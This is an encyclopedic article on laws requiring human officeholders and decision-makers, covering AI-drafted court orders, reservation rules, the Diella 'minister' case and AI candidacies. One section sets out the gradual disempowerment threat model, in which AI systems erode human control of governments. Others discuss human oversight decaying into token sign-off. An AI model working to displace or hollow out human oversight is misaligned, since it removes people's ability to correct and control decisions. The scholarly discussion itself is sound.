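# Legal requirements that officeholders and final decision-makers be human

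## What it means to reserve a decision to humans

A reserved decision is one that only a human may lawfully make. Examples include court judgments, jury verdicts, votes in an election or a parliament and, in most places, medical prescriptions. For most of legal history nobody had to state this requirement, because only people could make these decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write the judgment or the bill that a person then signs, and lawmakers, courts and professional bodies have started to specify which steps a person must still take. How much such rules achieve is disputed, because a rule can keep a person in charge of a decision or merely require a person to sign one that somebody or something else has in effect made.

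A 2025 order from a federal court in Mississippi was legally the judge's even though a clerk had used AI to help draft it. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It also quoted phrases that appear nowhere in the statute and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that an early draft had been docketed by mistake before the usual review. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi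 DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that in October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated a later injunction in the case and reassigned it to a different judge, but imposed no sanction.

At the appeal hearing on the order blocking the law, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, agreed that the errors were serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" it (Vance and Bose 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that invented citations had not swayed the result, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

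Wingate's own account is enough to establish that the text of the draft order went out without the review that should have caught its errors. Whether a judge decided the result is a separate question, and neither the signature nor the judge's later conduct gives an outsider much evidence about it. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals replaced an error-ridden opinion that staff had drafted with AI, and the corrected version again declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. A judge would do that whether he had made up his mind before any draft existed or had taken the conclusion from the draft and then stood by it.

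### Three kinds of rule

Laws and professional codes reserve decisions in three ways, which leave AI very different amounts of room.

An eligibility rule allows only humans to hold a given office, licence or vote. Delaware's corporation statute, for example, requires every company director to be a natural person. A final-decision rule lets AI contribute to a decision but requires a human to make or confirm it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is an example, restricting decisions "based solely on automated processing". The third kind of rule bans the use of AI for a task. Neals adopted such a ban after the New Jersey episode, forbidding clerks and interns to use AI when drafting opinions or orders, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

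An eligibility rule alone barely limits how the officeholder works. A Delaware director could give every board paper to a chatbot, vote as it recommends, and still be a natural person. Doing so might breach the director's other duties, but not the eligibility rule. Wingate also met every condition for holding judicial office.

Rules on final decisions differ in when they require a human to be involved. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa had followed the GDPR in prohibiting solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil, Uganda and others allowed them and gave the people affected some protection afterwards. Of the 19 policies on solely automated decisions that it discussed, twelve included a right to have a human review the decision. This right is much weaker than a requirement that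 a human approve the decision before it takes effect, because the review happens only if the affected person asks for it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person whose approval the process needs a "gate", and a person who can step in but need not a "switch". They argue that a gate is often no stronger a safeguard than a switch, because a person who must click "approve" on every case can do so without thinking, whereas a trained supervisor with the time and authority to step in may stop more errors while intervening in fewer cases. They read the EU's AI Act, which requires that humans can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, as requiring this kind of supervisor.

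Only a task ban covers the drafter, meaning whoever prepares the text, recommendation or list of options that the decision-maker receives. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines, adopted by Quebec's courts in 2026, that let judges use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. Such a ban is probably also the hardest of the three to enforce, because a finished judgment need not show where its sentences came from.

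Much of the older law has no explicit rule that an officeholder be human and requires it only by assumption. Article III of the US Constitution, which establishes the federal judiciary, sets no qualifications for judges. Article I uses the word "Person" in its qualifications for the House of Representatives, but the clause is meant to set a minimum age, a period of citizenship and a place of residence. Even Delaware's requirement that a director be a "natural person" is meant to stop companies from sitting on each other's boards, and it excludes software only incidentally. Rules that rest on assumption will usually keep a machine out of office, but they offer much less guidance on what an officeholder may delegate to one. Judges have long relied on clerks, and when no machine could write a judgment, nobody had to settle how much of it the judge must write.

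### Nominal and effective authority

Nominal authority is the legal right to decide, whoever in fact settles the outcome. Effective authority, which economists call real authority, is actual influence over the outcome. Different people or institutions held the two long before computers existed. In Britain, the monarch has nominal authority over legislation because a bill becomes law only with royal assent, but Parliament has effective authority because no monarch has refused assent since 1708.

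Legal consequences mostly depend on who holds nominal authority. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court upheld the judge's immunity from suit despite that allegation. Determining who holds effective authority requires a different test.

Under the counterfactual test used here, a reserved decision is ceremonial if its outcome would be the same with the human step removed, whatever the AI had proposed. "Removed" means that the AI's draft takes effect automatically. It cannot mean that the signature is missing, because then no decision would be issued, and every compulsory signature would count as decisive. Baum and Laux accept that consequence for their category of the gate, which covers any mandatory sign-off "however routine", so they separate the causal question from whether the person exercises judgment.

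The phrase "whatever the AI had proposed" matters because the actual draft may have been a good one. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 benefit rulings, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer (the human who must approve, change or reject each draft) reads them all closely, catches all 20 errors and approves the rest. Her approval rate is 98%, while a colleague who signs everything unread approves 100%. If the system improves until only one ruling in 1,000 is wrong, the careful reviewer approves 99.9%. Over a few hundred cases, nobody could then tell the two reviewers apart from their records, even though only the careful one still has authority over the decisions.

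Either kind of reviewer should therefore agree often with a good drafter. The difference between them shows in how they handle drafts that ought to fail. Baum and Laux similarly argue that a supervisor who watches and rightly never intervenes still matters if they would have stopped a defective output. Whether real reviewers would stop one is an empirical question, and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, is among those who fear that oversight can decay into "procedural theater".

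The Mississippi order shows how human review handled a bad draft. The first version went out with fabrications in it, and the corrected version still cited an appeals court case that does not exist, so human review twice failed to catch errors in the text. The test is inconclusive on the decision to block the law, because nobody outside the judge's chambers knows what would have happened if the draft had recommended the opposite.

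Effective authority also comes in degrees. A reviewer who would reject only an absurd draft technically passes the test. Another might rewrite half the sentences in a ruling without changing who wins, so counting edits can mislead as badly as counting approvals. Much depends on how the reviewer learned about the case. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who could have reached the same judgment independently from one whose judgment partly consists of the system's own representations. Judges mostly need to have read the evidence themselves to notice what a draft leaves out, however carefully they read the draft.

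### The gradual disempowerment argument

One argument for reserving decisions to humans concerns why governments look after their people, and has little to do with the quality of any single ruling.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why states, economies and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people in order to run, and even a dictator depends on some of their work and cooperation. Governments live largely on taxes from their citizens' work, so they gain from a healthy and educated population. Armies and police forces consist of people, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Officials apply the law with some discretion.

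They argue from history that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers pushed states towards public schooling and wider political rights. Rentier states, by contrast, have less need to listen to their citizens because they live on oil or similar income rather than taxes.

AI would weaken governments' need for their citizens. If machines do most of the work, they will also generate most of the tax revenue, and they could staff much of the administration and the security services. Citizens would then have only their votes to influence government. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue and humans would "nominally maintain sovereignty", while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on what to legislate, how to word it and even what the existing law is. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms and governments adopt AI when their rivals do, those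 that hold back fall behind, and the winners use their wealth to shape the next round of rules.

Reserving decisions to humans by law seems a natural response when a government no longer needs people to do the work. A statute can still make a person necessary by requiring a human signature for any ruling to be valid. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, alongside limits on AI autonomy and on AI ownership of assets. On their premises, I think the best argument for such a rule is that it leaves humans a veto, which may still matter after years of disuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds, in support of this view, that dependence on AI does not necessarily disempower people, and does so permanently only if they have lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A right of refusal that officials still understand well enough to exercise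 could be one of those means.

But the same argument also gives reason to doubt that reserving decisions to humans will work for long. A reservation rule sacrifices speed, money or accuracy, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to get round the rule to grow with the size of the sacrifice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the same pressure on companies, where a firm that would prefer to keep its human staff may have to replace them because automated competitors perform better. An agency can get round a signature rule legally, by keeping the official and sending her 400 drafts a day, too many to review properly. Countries that enforce their rules strictly may also fall behind countries that don't, leaving the strongest economies in places where citizens have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such limits will probably serve "mostly as stopgaps".

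A rule that reserves a decision to humans also depends on the legislature, which can repeal it. On this account, legislatures listen to citizens partly because the state needs those citizens. Governments had to take a soldier's refusal to fight seriously because they had no other soldiers. But an official's refusal to sign matters only as long as those in power would rather follow the rule than change it.

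The historical evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has drawn large oil revenues for half a century and remains a solid democracy, and its institutions were in place before the oil revenues began. If Norway is any guide, timing matters a great deal, which is a reason to write rules reserving decisions to humans while governments still depend on people.

The shift to drafting with AI is already well advanced. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) describes a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen that found courts using AI for judicial as well as administrative tasks. Spatola takes its use across government as given, and Vance and Bose report that judges are punishing more lawyers for AI errors as use in the profession rises. Poor first drafts are no longer the main obstacle to using AI. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas wrote 130 pages of findings and conclusions in the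 traditional way, released them, and then had an AI tool draft findings in the same case to compare how long each took. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* presents the results as evidence that AI drafts could make courts more efficient, once a person has checked the facts.

In Mississippi, the state's lawyers found that an order named parties who were not in the case, and these fabrications revealed that AI had drafted it. Better drafts will contain fewer such errors, so a judge who adopts a sound AI draft unread will file the same document as a judge who has checked every line.

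## What a human decision-maker is supposed to secure

A careful judge and a careless one can issue the same sound judgment, which raises the question of what the careful reading adds. One answer is fewer mistakes, but that justifies requiring a human only where people make fewer mistakes than machines, and for many kinds of decision they may not. Most defenders of human decision-makers therefore also give reasons that would hold even if machines were more accurate.

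### Reasons for insisting on a person

The most practical reason to require a human decision-maker is that the public can blame a person and remove them. Voters can turn out a legislator, a medical board can strike off a doctor, and the US Senate can remove a federal judge after impeachment. The prospect of disgrace also gives officials a motive to take care. Software has no career to lose, and if an agency only retrains or switches off a faulty system, nobody has answered for the harm. When a system produces a bad ruling, the vendor can blame the agency's data, the agency can blame the vendor's design, and the official can blame both. A law that names one person as the decision-maker makes it harder to shift blame this way, but it does not give that person the means to prevent the error. Punishing an official who had 400 files to sign that day mostly discourages others from taking the job.

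Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that, regardless of results, the people who judge should be people who could find themselves judged. They call this condition role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, although they concede that role-reversibility is not why juries arose. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be tried under it. This gives the verdict a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes judgment a form of self-rule, in which members of a community apply to each other the rules they all live under. An AI judge does not meet this condition, however well it reasons, because no court can imprison it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

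Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy could not be automated even in principle. They present this as a matter of duty, so it would still apply if machines became better judges by every measure of outcome. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. If the aim is to stop judges from being callous towards people unlike themselves, for instance, testing and appeals might achieve it even when the judge is a machine that could never be judged itself. The disagreement is about whether judgment by someone subject to the same law is valuable in itself. Even among humans, role-reversibility describes jurors drawn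 by lot well but a well-paid judge ruling on asylum or disability benefits rather poorly.

Arguments from dignity focus on the person affected by a decision. Tamez and Symons note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that recent debates tend to connect dignity with the intrinsic value of each human being. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, quoted by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gives a more definite account for courts, in which law respects people by treating them as having "a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to them. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that courts are distinguished by the losing side's chance to present proofs and arguments. A hearing before something that cannot respond to reasons would then be a sham. Current AI systems do change their conclusions when given a better argument, so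 the objection now has to be that they do not respond to reasons in the right way.

Another dignity objection is that machines judge people by statistics about other people. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines it through an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of the odds, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. If the screen is not blue, the owner has made an unlucky guess, but the friend's eyesight may be faulty. Only her belief depends on what is on the screen, and punishment deters people only if it depends in the same way on what they did. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the defendant's, that governments mostly use machine learning to predict the future rather than to establish past facts, and that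 human officials do not always have individual evidence either.

The remaining reason to require humans is that they can limit a ruler's power by refusing orders. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a ruler who needs many soldiers to carry out an order has to reckon with their refusal. Civilian officials can refuse too. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox, as an automated system would have done at the first request. The refusals did not save Cox's job, but they made the order a national scandal, and Nixon was out of office within ten months.

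Huq accepts part of this. He writes that relying exclusively on machines makes each use of state power easier, so a human role can restrain it, for example by holding down the number of drone strikes. But he doubts that an individual right is the way to secure that restraint, because scattered individuals under pressure from the state will not reliably use such a right, and a political system can place its checks elsewhere. His doubt applies mainly to rights that a person must invoke, like the right to human review on request, and less to a rule that requires a human to make the final decision in every case.

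### The case for a machine

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes choosing judges by the quality of their work. An AI program and, say, ten average human performers would each complete ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts would grade the results without knowing who produced which. Volokh names the test after John Henry, the railway worker of American folk song who outdrove a steam drill and died. An AI judge would only have to match the average candidate for the post, just as a steam drill only had to beat an ordinary crew, not John Henry, to be useful to the railway.

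For questions of law, the expert panel would grade opinions by how persuasive they are. A program that can write winning briefs for either side can also write the best opinion for each possible outcome and then issue the most persuasive one. Volokh argues that if that opinion persuades the experts, they have concluded that the result is right.

On the objection about compassion, Volokh quotes a song against his own position. Yuliy Kim wrote it in 1968 in honour of two lawyers who defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In it, Kim reproaches the judges for failing to understand people even though they are people themselves. Volokh answers that we need compassionate judgments, whoever or whatever writes them, and that a panel can grade for compassion too. The song supports his case more than he acknowledges, since the judges in it were human. On prejudice, he points out that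 testers can give a program the same case twice and change only the defendant's race, which they cannot reliably do with a human judge.

Volokh suggests that once judges consistently adopt the drafts of an AI staff attorney, it would make sense to let the AI decide. This step in his argument is much weaker than the contest, because a judge who signs everything unread also adopts every draft, so a high adoption rate is poor evidence of quality. The contest avoids that problem, but a panel grading opinions on law can miss a decisive fact that the opinion left out, and Volokh himself wants a different test for fact-finding. A persuasive opinion also doesn't show that the program is secure. Volokh rightly treats hacking as a serious practical worry, because an attacker who compromised one widely used program could influence every court that ran it, while someone trying to corrupt a thousand judges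 would have to approach each of them.

Huq's alternative is a legal right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". The tool would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Someone harmed by a bad tool would be owed a better tool. Huq uses Flint, Michigan, to show that preferring human decisions can do harm. In 2018 the city gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and, under community pressure, went back to human choices that found far fewer. He also describes a case in which human review helped. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

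Huq argues, contrary to the usual view, that dignity can favour machine decisions. A welfare applicant may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through her failings than to have a machine do it. This is plausible for a claims office, but less so for a murder trial, which is partly meant to be a public reckoning. Huq limits machine decisions to high-volume matters with plenty of past data, such as welfare and bail, and excludes questions with a moral component. He was writing about tools that predict one specified outcome. Language models can now draft a full judgment on a contested question, so the technical reason for that limit is weaker, but it is no easier to settle who should make society's moral choices.

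The legal scholar Cary Coglianese largely agrees with Huq. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), he writes that human biases can be very hard to remove, while engineers can in principle correct a machine's biases mathematically. He also expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. They already like some automated procedures. For example, eBay customers who have used its automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute, though these disputes are far less serious than a custody hearing.

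Delay may be the best argument on this side. Coglianese notes that some administrative systems leave people waiting years for a decision, and someone who waits three years for a disability benefit goes without it for that time, even if the ruling is good. Volokh makes a similar point about cost. People who cannot afford a lawyer often have no useful access to a court, so without a machine judge they may realistically have no judge. Having a human sign AI drafts could save some of the same time, but the human then becomes the slowest part of the process, and managers will want her to read faster.

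Advocates of machine judges have become bolder as the technology has improved. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) addresses textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute and nothing else. Kieffaber imagines a country in 2030 where elected humans write the laws and a state language model called "Judge.AI" applies them and can advise people in advance. He argues that textualists have to welcome this or admit they are not textualists. His argument has much less force for anyone who thinks judging also involves discretion.

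In November 2026 Zoe McCallum published a post entitled "I would rather be judged by a robot" on Inforrm's Blog. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, summarises her case in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026). He reports her view that an AI knows all the law, is not swayed by the time of day, now invents far less, and is less biased than people. He objects that human judgment picks up countless variations between people that nobody can name. That may be true, but a feeling about a defendant that nobody can name can just as easily be prejudice. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue more carefully that showing humans decide badly does not show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of flaws leaves out.

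### Whether people find human decisions fairer

Defenders of human judges also say that people accept a ruling more readily from an equal. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in June 2026 that a judge needs "an ability to empathise with human beings". He also predicted that people who lose a case will find the result harder to accept if a machine appears to have decided it. Several research teams have tested something close to that prediction.

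Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments with a large US sample. In the first, each participant read one story in which a man was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning, giving eight procedures for each story. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

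Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer. But a hearing raised the ratings for both the human and the AI judge, even though in the AI judge's hearing Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An AI judge that offered a hearing, or more understandable reasoning, could be rated as fair as a human judge who did not. An exploratory analysis linked the gap between human and AI judges to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness more than to doubts about whether Smith had his say or whether the judge understood him. This is a problem for Sumption's argument, because machines can become more accurate and thorough.

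In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (2026), Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach found the same preference for humans among 4,250 participants, who read about decisions on where to send refugees, who gets a daycare place and who gets into university. Giving sufficiently individual reasons also made the decisions seem fairer.

The most important result for rules that require a human signature comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). Its two experiments, with 7,651 participants, compared a human judge, an algorithm, and a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. They also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Adding the human eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the review was minimal. Similarly,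 participants in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) rated AI judges as less fair but saw little difference between human judges and humans working with AI.

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely for White participants and for conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. An earlier abstract of the study, HKU's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, reports that Black participants rated the mixed courts as less fair than White participants did. Perhaps people with more reason to distrust courts are slower to treat an official's involvement as a safeguard, though the ratings alone cannot establish that.

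The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. If a glance from a judge satisfies the public as well as a proper reading does, public opinion will not push courts towards proper readings. People may also react differently to losing their own case than to rating a stranger's on a screen. Attitudes can shift quickly. Volokh cites polls in which Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978.

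### A different test for each reason

A judge who signs every AI draft unread would still meet the barest demand for accountability, because her name is on the ruling and the authorities can discipline or remove her. The experimental evidence suggests she would also satisfy most of the public, at least if people believed she had glanced at the file. Whether she satisfies role-reversibility is more doubtful. She could be a defendant herself one day, but that could not have influenced a ruling she never considered. And if dignity requires a fellow human to weigh the losing side's arguments, she has not met that requirement.

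An official who approves drafts without checking them offers no protection against error. Catching errors takes a person with the time and knowledge to find the fault in a draft, and the willingness to reject it. Protecting against abuse of power demands less of an official day to day but more in a crisis. She could approve thousands of routine orders without checking them and still be a safeguard if she recognised and refused an outrageous one, provided that her superiors could not turn to the next person in line, as Nixon did. The number of officials also matters. An agency that replaces 1,000 caseworkers with an AI system and one signatory still has a human making every final decision, but it has 999 fewer people who might refuse.

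Some of these requirements conflict. Accountability depends on somebody being able to remove the decision-maker, but people who fear for their jobs are less likely to refuse. US federal judges hold office for life so that they can rule against the government, and the Senate had removed only eight of them by 2025. It is much harder for a junior official on a short contract to refuse, although such an official is much easier to blame than a judge.

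## Rules on who may vote or hold public office

The conditions that keep machines out of public office are mostly old ones, such as citizenship, age and an oath.

### How the wording excludes AI

The US Constitution's clause on the House of Representatives begins "No Person shall be a Representative" and requires representatives to be at least twenty-five and to have been citizens for at least seven years. Germany's Basic Law gives the vote to "any person who has attained the age of eighteen". Denmark's constitution gives it to "any Danish subject" who is old enough and lives permanently in the realm, and generally lets anyone who can vote stand for parliament.

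The word "person" is the weakest barrier to software in these rules. In British statutes it includes companies unless the context indicates otherwise, and US federal statutes follow a similar rule. Minimum ages would not exclude all software either, since a program released in 1990 is now over thirty-five. Citizenship is the main barrier, because people acquire it by birth, descent or naturalisation, and none of these is open to software. But each state decides who its citizens are, and in October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, without explaining what rights came with the status.

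Many offices also require an oath, which is supposed to bind someone who would be ashamed to break it or could be punished for doing so. A speech synthesiser could only pronounce the words. Under a British Act of 1866, a member of the House of Commons who votes without having sworn or affirmed loses the seat.

The official who receives a nomination often has little power to apply these conditions. A British returning officer, who runs the election in a constituency, mainly checks that the papers are in order, including the candidate's signed consent and date of birth. An election court decides more substantive questions about eligibility if somebody challenges the result. In the United States, each house of Congress judges the qualifications of its own members. A form signed by a chatbot would probably fail even a check of the paperwork. The best-known AI candidacies avoided that problem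 because a human signed the form.

### Candidates who promised to follow a machine

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 with a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's ChatGPT and named VIC, for "virtual integrated citizen". He promised that VIC would work through the city's documents and make the decisions, while he attended the meetings and signed the papers. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a qualified elector may run for office and that a bot cannot be one. Local officials kept Miller on the ballot under his own name because he met the conditions himself. He won 327 votes in the August primary, about 3%, and was eliminated.

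The eligibility rule worked as written but didn't change what Miller offered voters. OpenAI interfered with his plan far more than the state did. During the campaign, the company cut off his access for breaking its rules on political use. If he had won and kept his promise, an AI supplier could have changed the mayor's decisions by updating a model or halted them by closing his account.

In Britain's general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as the human behind "AI Steve", an avatar that talked to voters. He came last, with 179 votes. His plan gave the AI a smaller role than Miller's did. The AI would turn residents' suggestions into proposals, a panel of local people would score them, and Endacott would vote in Parliament for those that won majority support. This raised no legal problem because Endacott himself was the candidate and would have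 been the member of Parliament.

An artists' collective and others founded the Synthetic Party in Denmark in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. The party drew its programme from a model trained on the texts of Danish fringe parties since 1970, and aimed to represent the fifth of Danes who do not vote. Leader Lars could not stand for parliament, so human members promised to carry out the programme. The party did not get on the ballot for that year's election because it collected only a handful of the just over 20,000 voters' declarations that a new party needed.

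Japan's AI Party has come closest to power. Its founder, Michihito Matsuda, ran for mayor of Tama, in western Tokyo, in 2018 with a humanoid robot as the face of his campaign, and lost. The party, founded the next year, says it entrusts all policy-making to AI. Its candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024 campaigned as "AI Mayor" and finished 17th of 56. But in March 2024 Tsukasa Yuji, a human nominated by the party, won a seat on the town assembly of Kosaka, in northern Japan. He legally holds the seat and can decide whether to vote as an AI recommends.

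All these candidates used the same gap in eligibility rules, which bar machines from standing but not humans who promise to follow a machine's output. Politicians made similar promises before AI. From 2002, a local Swedish party called Demoex held a council seat in Vallentuna, near Stockholm, and its councillor voted as members decided online.

Such promises are hard to ban and hard to enforce. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the US Supreme Court reversed a Kentucky ruling that had voided a man's election because he had promised to take a lower salary. The Court held that free speech protected the promise. A law against pledging obedience to a chatbot would face a similar objection. As for enforcement, Denmark's constitution says that members of parliament are "bound solely by their own consciences", so a member elected for the Synthetic Party could have ignored its programme.

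A mayor like Miller would therefore have kept a veto over every decision. If he was never prepared to use it, his decisions would have been ceremonial. He would have kept some effective authority if he was willing to refuse an outrageous proposal, but doing so would have broken his main campaign promise.

### Albania's "minister"

Albania's government went further than these candidates and presented the AI itself as a minister. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister of state for artificial intelligence and promised that it would rid public tenders of corruption. Corruption was a real problem, and *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) cites data showing that Albania has prosecuted 30 former high officials in corruption-related cases.

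Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and only adult citizens are eligible. Prime Minister Rama and President Bajram Begaj avoided direct conflict with that rule by giving Rama legal responsibility for Diella, the virtual minister. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the opposition objected to the decree that made him directly responsible. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement broke the constitution, he stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, according to Courthouse News. On September 18, 2025, Rama played parliament a video of Diella giving a speech. Opposition members protested and did not vote, and 82 Socialist members approved the new government.

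Thirty-nine opposition members then asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two presidential decrees. They argued that Begaj had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute. According to Startmag's *Why Diella ... ended up in the dock*, their broader political objection was to delegating public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices.

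On October 8, 2026, the court rejected the challenge by a majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the court's statement in full. In it, the court said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It then found that none of three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees applied. The court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes over powers between institutions, but the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute. It can also rule on whether an officeholder is eligible, but it found that this case involved no officeholder.

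The full reasons followed on November 9. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, and concluded that the rules on ministers' eligibility do not apply to it. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

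In the court's view, the eligibility requirements apply only to people, so Diella did not fail them and the government may continue to call the program a minister. But the same reasoning leaves the program with no powers, so when Albania awards a contract, the award must legally be the act of a human official or a public body. Although the opposition lost the case, the court stated fairly clearly that Diella cannot make legal decisions.

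It is harder to establish what Diella does in practice. The court called it a tool for processing data in procurement and tendering. Rama has described it in both modest and grand terms. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that it was an AI instrument, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). On November 17 he presented a new model of centralised procurement, with a video message from Diella. According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026), he said that everything passes through Diella. But at the same event he announced a second avatar, Gjoni, and said that in future the two "will be much more in control of the process", according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* (translated from Albanian). This suggests that people still run most of the process fourteen months after the appointment.

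Diella could still have great power in practice. If it ranks the bids and officials always sign for the top one, it decides who wins, whatever the court says about powers. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* expected the software to decide at least partly which bids succeed, but noted that the details of how it would work were not public. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether an official would ever overrule it.

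They also cannot tell who shapes Diella's output. Startmag reports that anti-corruption prosecutors ordered house arrest for the director of the state agency that developed Diella and her deputy, on suspicion that tenders went to friendly companies. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still going on in September 2026. The allegations concern the agency's own contracts, and nobody has shown that anyone tampered with Diella. But the people who configure an AI minister can still take bribes, even though the AI itself cannot.

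### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have tried to settle the matter by declaring that AI is not a legal person. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human or a company. Idaho acted first, with a 2022 statute saying that AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. Under Utah's 2024 law, government bodies may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" things including AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The lists suggest that legislators were at least as concerned about lawsuits on behalf of natural features such as rivers as they were about AI.

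Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them "the status of person or any form of legal personhood". It would also bar them from marrying or serving as company directors or managers. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's two-year session ends in December 2026. Minnesota's SF 4114 and Kansas's HB 2766 are similar proposals.

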